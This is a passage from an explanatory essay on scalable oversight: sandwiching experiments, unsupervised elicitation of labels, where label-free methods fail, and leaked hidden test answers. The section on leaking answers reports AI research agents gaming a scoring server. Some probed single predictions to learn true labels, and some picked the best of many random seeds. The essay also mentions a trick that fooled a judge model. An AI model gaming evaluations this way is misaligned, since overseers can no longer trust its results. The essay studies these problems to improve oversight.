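A small model makes mistakes because it lacks ability, while a person may also be rushed, flattered or misled. Sandwiching tests supervision by real people. Researchers choose a model whose ability on some task lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts try to get good work out of the model without expert help, and then the experts, who serve as the hidden oracle, grade the result. For instance, people with no medical training might supervise a model that gives medical advice, and doctors would grade the advice.

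Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a small version with answer keys in place of experts. Participants answered questions from MMLU, a test covering many subjects, and questions about QuALITY passages under a time limit. They could chat with an assistant that was often wrong. They did substantially better than the assistant alone and better than they did without it, so they must have accepted some of its correct answers and rejected some of its mistakes.

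This shows that non-experts can get useful information from an unreliable model, but the model wasn't trained on their approval. Such training could make its mistakes harder to reject. The disputed QuALITY experiment on misleading arguments was designed to test this.

Sandwiching also needs experts who can recognize good work and who broadly agree on what it is. Its findings can only be extrapolated to tasks beyond the experts' own ability. If a method brings non-experts up to the level of doctors, the same method might help doctors supervise a model that knows more medicine than they do, but no one could grade the result.

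### Training without any outside labels

If human labels are unreliable, a developer could try doing without them. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had models label their own training data. Their method, internal coherence maximization, searches for a set of labels that fit together, according to the score

score = α × (how well the model can predict each label from all the others) − (number of contradictions)

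where α sets the balance between the two parts. A contradiction might be two different answers to the same problem that are both marked correct. The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step, the model labels one more example in the light of the existing labels, the program repairs any contradictions, and it keeps the change if the score improves. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, which helps it escape from a poor early choice.

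The table compares models trained on these labels with models trained on outside labels.

| Task | Accuracy with outside labels | Accuracy with the model's own labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematics solutions (GSM8K) | 78.1 (true labels) | 77.0 |
| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0 (true labels) | 90.9 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response (Alpaca) | 65.5 (human labels) | 68.0 |
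| Telling whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post | 80.5 (true labels) | 79.7 |

The blog task, predicting a blogger's gender, comes closest to one that people can't check. Five annotators were right on 60% of a test sample and 54% of the examples they labelled for training, where guessing would give 50%. The bloggers had stated their own gender, so the experimenters had true labels that didn't depend on anyone's judgement. The model did much worse when prompted with the human labels than with its own.

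The Alpaca result is weaker evidence because that task has no oracle. The test labels record the majority view of four people, while each training label came from one person. A model can therefore beat the human labels by avoiding one person's random errors, but the test can't reveal mistakes that most people share.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues also randomly corrupted true labels until they were exactly as accurate as the model's own. The model did substantially better with its own labels, which supports the idea that the kind of error matters as well as the rate.

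The method can elicit only what a model already associates with the task. When the experimenters secretly defined the better of two poems as the one containing the word "sun", the method did no better than guessing. No model could have inferred that preference from a request to pick the better poem.

A larger test compared two assistants based on Claude 4 Sonnet, one trained with a reward model built from the model's own labels and the other with a reward model built from Anthropic's human labels. The two scored about the same on average, with the first doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code. But the scores came from another reward model, so the comparison has the same weakness as gold-model experiments.

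In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that standard benchmarks make unsupervised elicitation methods look too reliable. They tested several methods that use no labels, and others that learn from labels on an easier task, on data chosen to be difficult for them. They did not test internal coherence maximization itself, but they included a related method that needs less compute.

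In one test, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy when the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem. In another, the model was prompted to judge whether political statements were true, but nearly every method's labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth. The methods seemed to find whichever distinction was most prominent to the model, regardless of which one the prompt specified.

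The methods also had trouble when almost all the training examples were of one kind. When at least 99% of the computer commands in the training data were harmless, only one method ranked a harmless sequence above a malicious one more than 75% of the time. That method had learned only from labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. It succeeded 87% of the time with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 67% with an 8-billion-parameter one. On questions with no correct answer, such as political opinions, the methods were about as confident as they were about mathematics. Canavan and colleagues warn that where nobody has true labels, such failures could go unnoticed until they cause serious harm.

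### When the hidden answers leak

A hidden-oracle test is convincing only if the answers stay hidden while researchers develop the method. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that spent five days looking for better ways to train a strong model on a weak model's labels. The agents had no true labels, but they could submit predictions to a server that returned the fraction of the performance gap recovered. They reached 0.97 on a chat preference dataset, compared with the 0.23 that two human researchers had reached in seven days.

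*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gives a fuller account of how information leaked through the scores. An agent could learn the true label of a test example by changing its prediction on that example and seeing whether the score rose. Some agents did this for the examples they were least sure about. Others trained many models that differed only in their random seed and kept the one that scored best. Anthropic disqualified the exploits it detected, but unlimited submissions had in effect made the test data part of the development process.

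A better test is to apply the finished method to new data. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The second-best recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse on code. It relied on the student's initial predictions, which were poor on code. When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, accuracy rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

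Even careful human researchers can adapt a method to the answers without meaning to. Burns and colleagues say they checked results against true labels many times while refining their methods. To reduce the risk of overfitting, they left out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks until the end.

### Reasons to expect findings to carry over, and reasons to doubt it

The case for transfer is that the same patterns appear in many settings. The true score rises and then falls under optimization whether the proxy is a reward model, a rubric judge or a faulty program checker, and whether the oracle is a gold model, a test suite or an answer key. A similar decline occurs in weak-to-strong training without reinforcement learning. The explanations for these patterns also don't depend on whether the answers can be checked. For example, selecting the highest-scoring of many responses favours overrated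 ones even if nobody can identify them. It would therefore be surprising if these effects disappeared on tasks with no answer key.

This argument supports carrying over the direction of an effect or the shape of a curve. It gives much less support to carrying over a specific number, since the same pair of models had 46% recovery on one set of questions and 4% on another.

One objection is that models may copy people's mistakes more readily than a small model's. Burns and colleagues point out that language models learn from vast amounts of human writing and are likely to become very good at predicting what a person would say. A model trained on human labels might therefore predict the evaluator's verdict instead of the truth. The student models in their experiments had not been trained on comparable amounts of small models' mistakes, so the results may be too optimistic. They had also probably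 seen similar questions and answers in pretraining, and knowledge beyond what people have written down might be harder to bring out.

Another objection is that mistakes are probably easier to see on tasks with oracles than on other tasks, since most answer keys exist because somebody was able to work out the answers. If evaluators miss 10% of wrong answers on tasks with a key and 40% on tasks without one, a study of the first group will report 10% however many people it recruits. The blog task avoids this problem because its answers came from a record rather than a judge. Other tasks with recorded answers, such as predicting events that have since happened, could avoid it too.

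The hardest problem is that a model more capable than its judge can trigger mistakes that earlier responses never did. A judge's measured error rate describes only the responses it has seen. For instance, no measurement on the starting model's responses would have predicted the refusal trick that fooled GPT-OSS-120B, and a less capable model might never have found it.

These objections all suggest that measurements on checkable tasks underestimate the damage from imperfect feedback, but some evidence suggests the opposite. Larger student models copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, and Bowman and colleagues' participants judged better with a model's help. A more capable model might therefore be harmed less by the same flawed labels, at least until training starts to reward it for exploiting them.

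### What to check before applying a number to another task

A comparison of checkable and uncheckable tasks should start with what the model already knows about each. Imperfect labels can be enough to bring out existing knowledge, but they teach new knowledge poorly. The model's accuracy before training only roughly indicates which is happening. The comparison should also cover whether the model and the judge have the evidence they need to reach the right answer.

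It matters whether the judges' mistakes are random or follow a pattern the model can learn. If the new prompts or responses differ from those in the original experiment, there may also be a transfer loss that better labels won't reduce.

The amount of optimization should be similar too. The reader needs the three scores behind any performance gap recovered. Results on data the researchers used while developing their method deserve less weight than results on data they saved for the end.

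If experts can grade even a small sample of responses on the new task, their grades are better evidence than any figure from other tasks. With 200 graded responses from each of two models that are right about 60% of the time, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. A sample of this size is too small to confirm a 3-point loss in accuracy, but it would usually reveal a 15-point loss. The sample should include responses from late in training.
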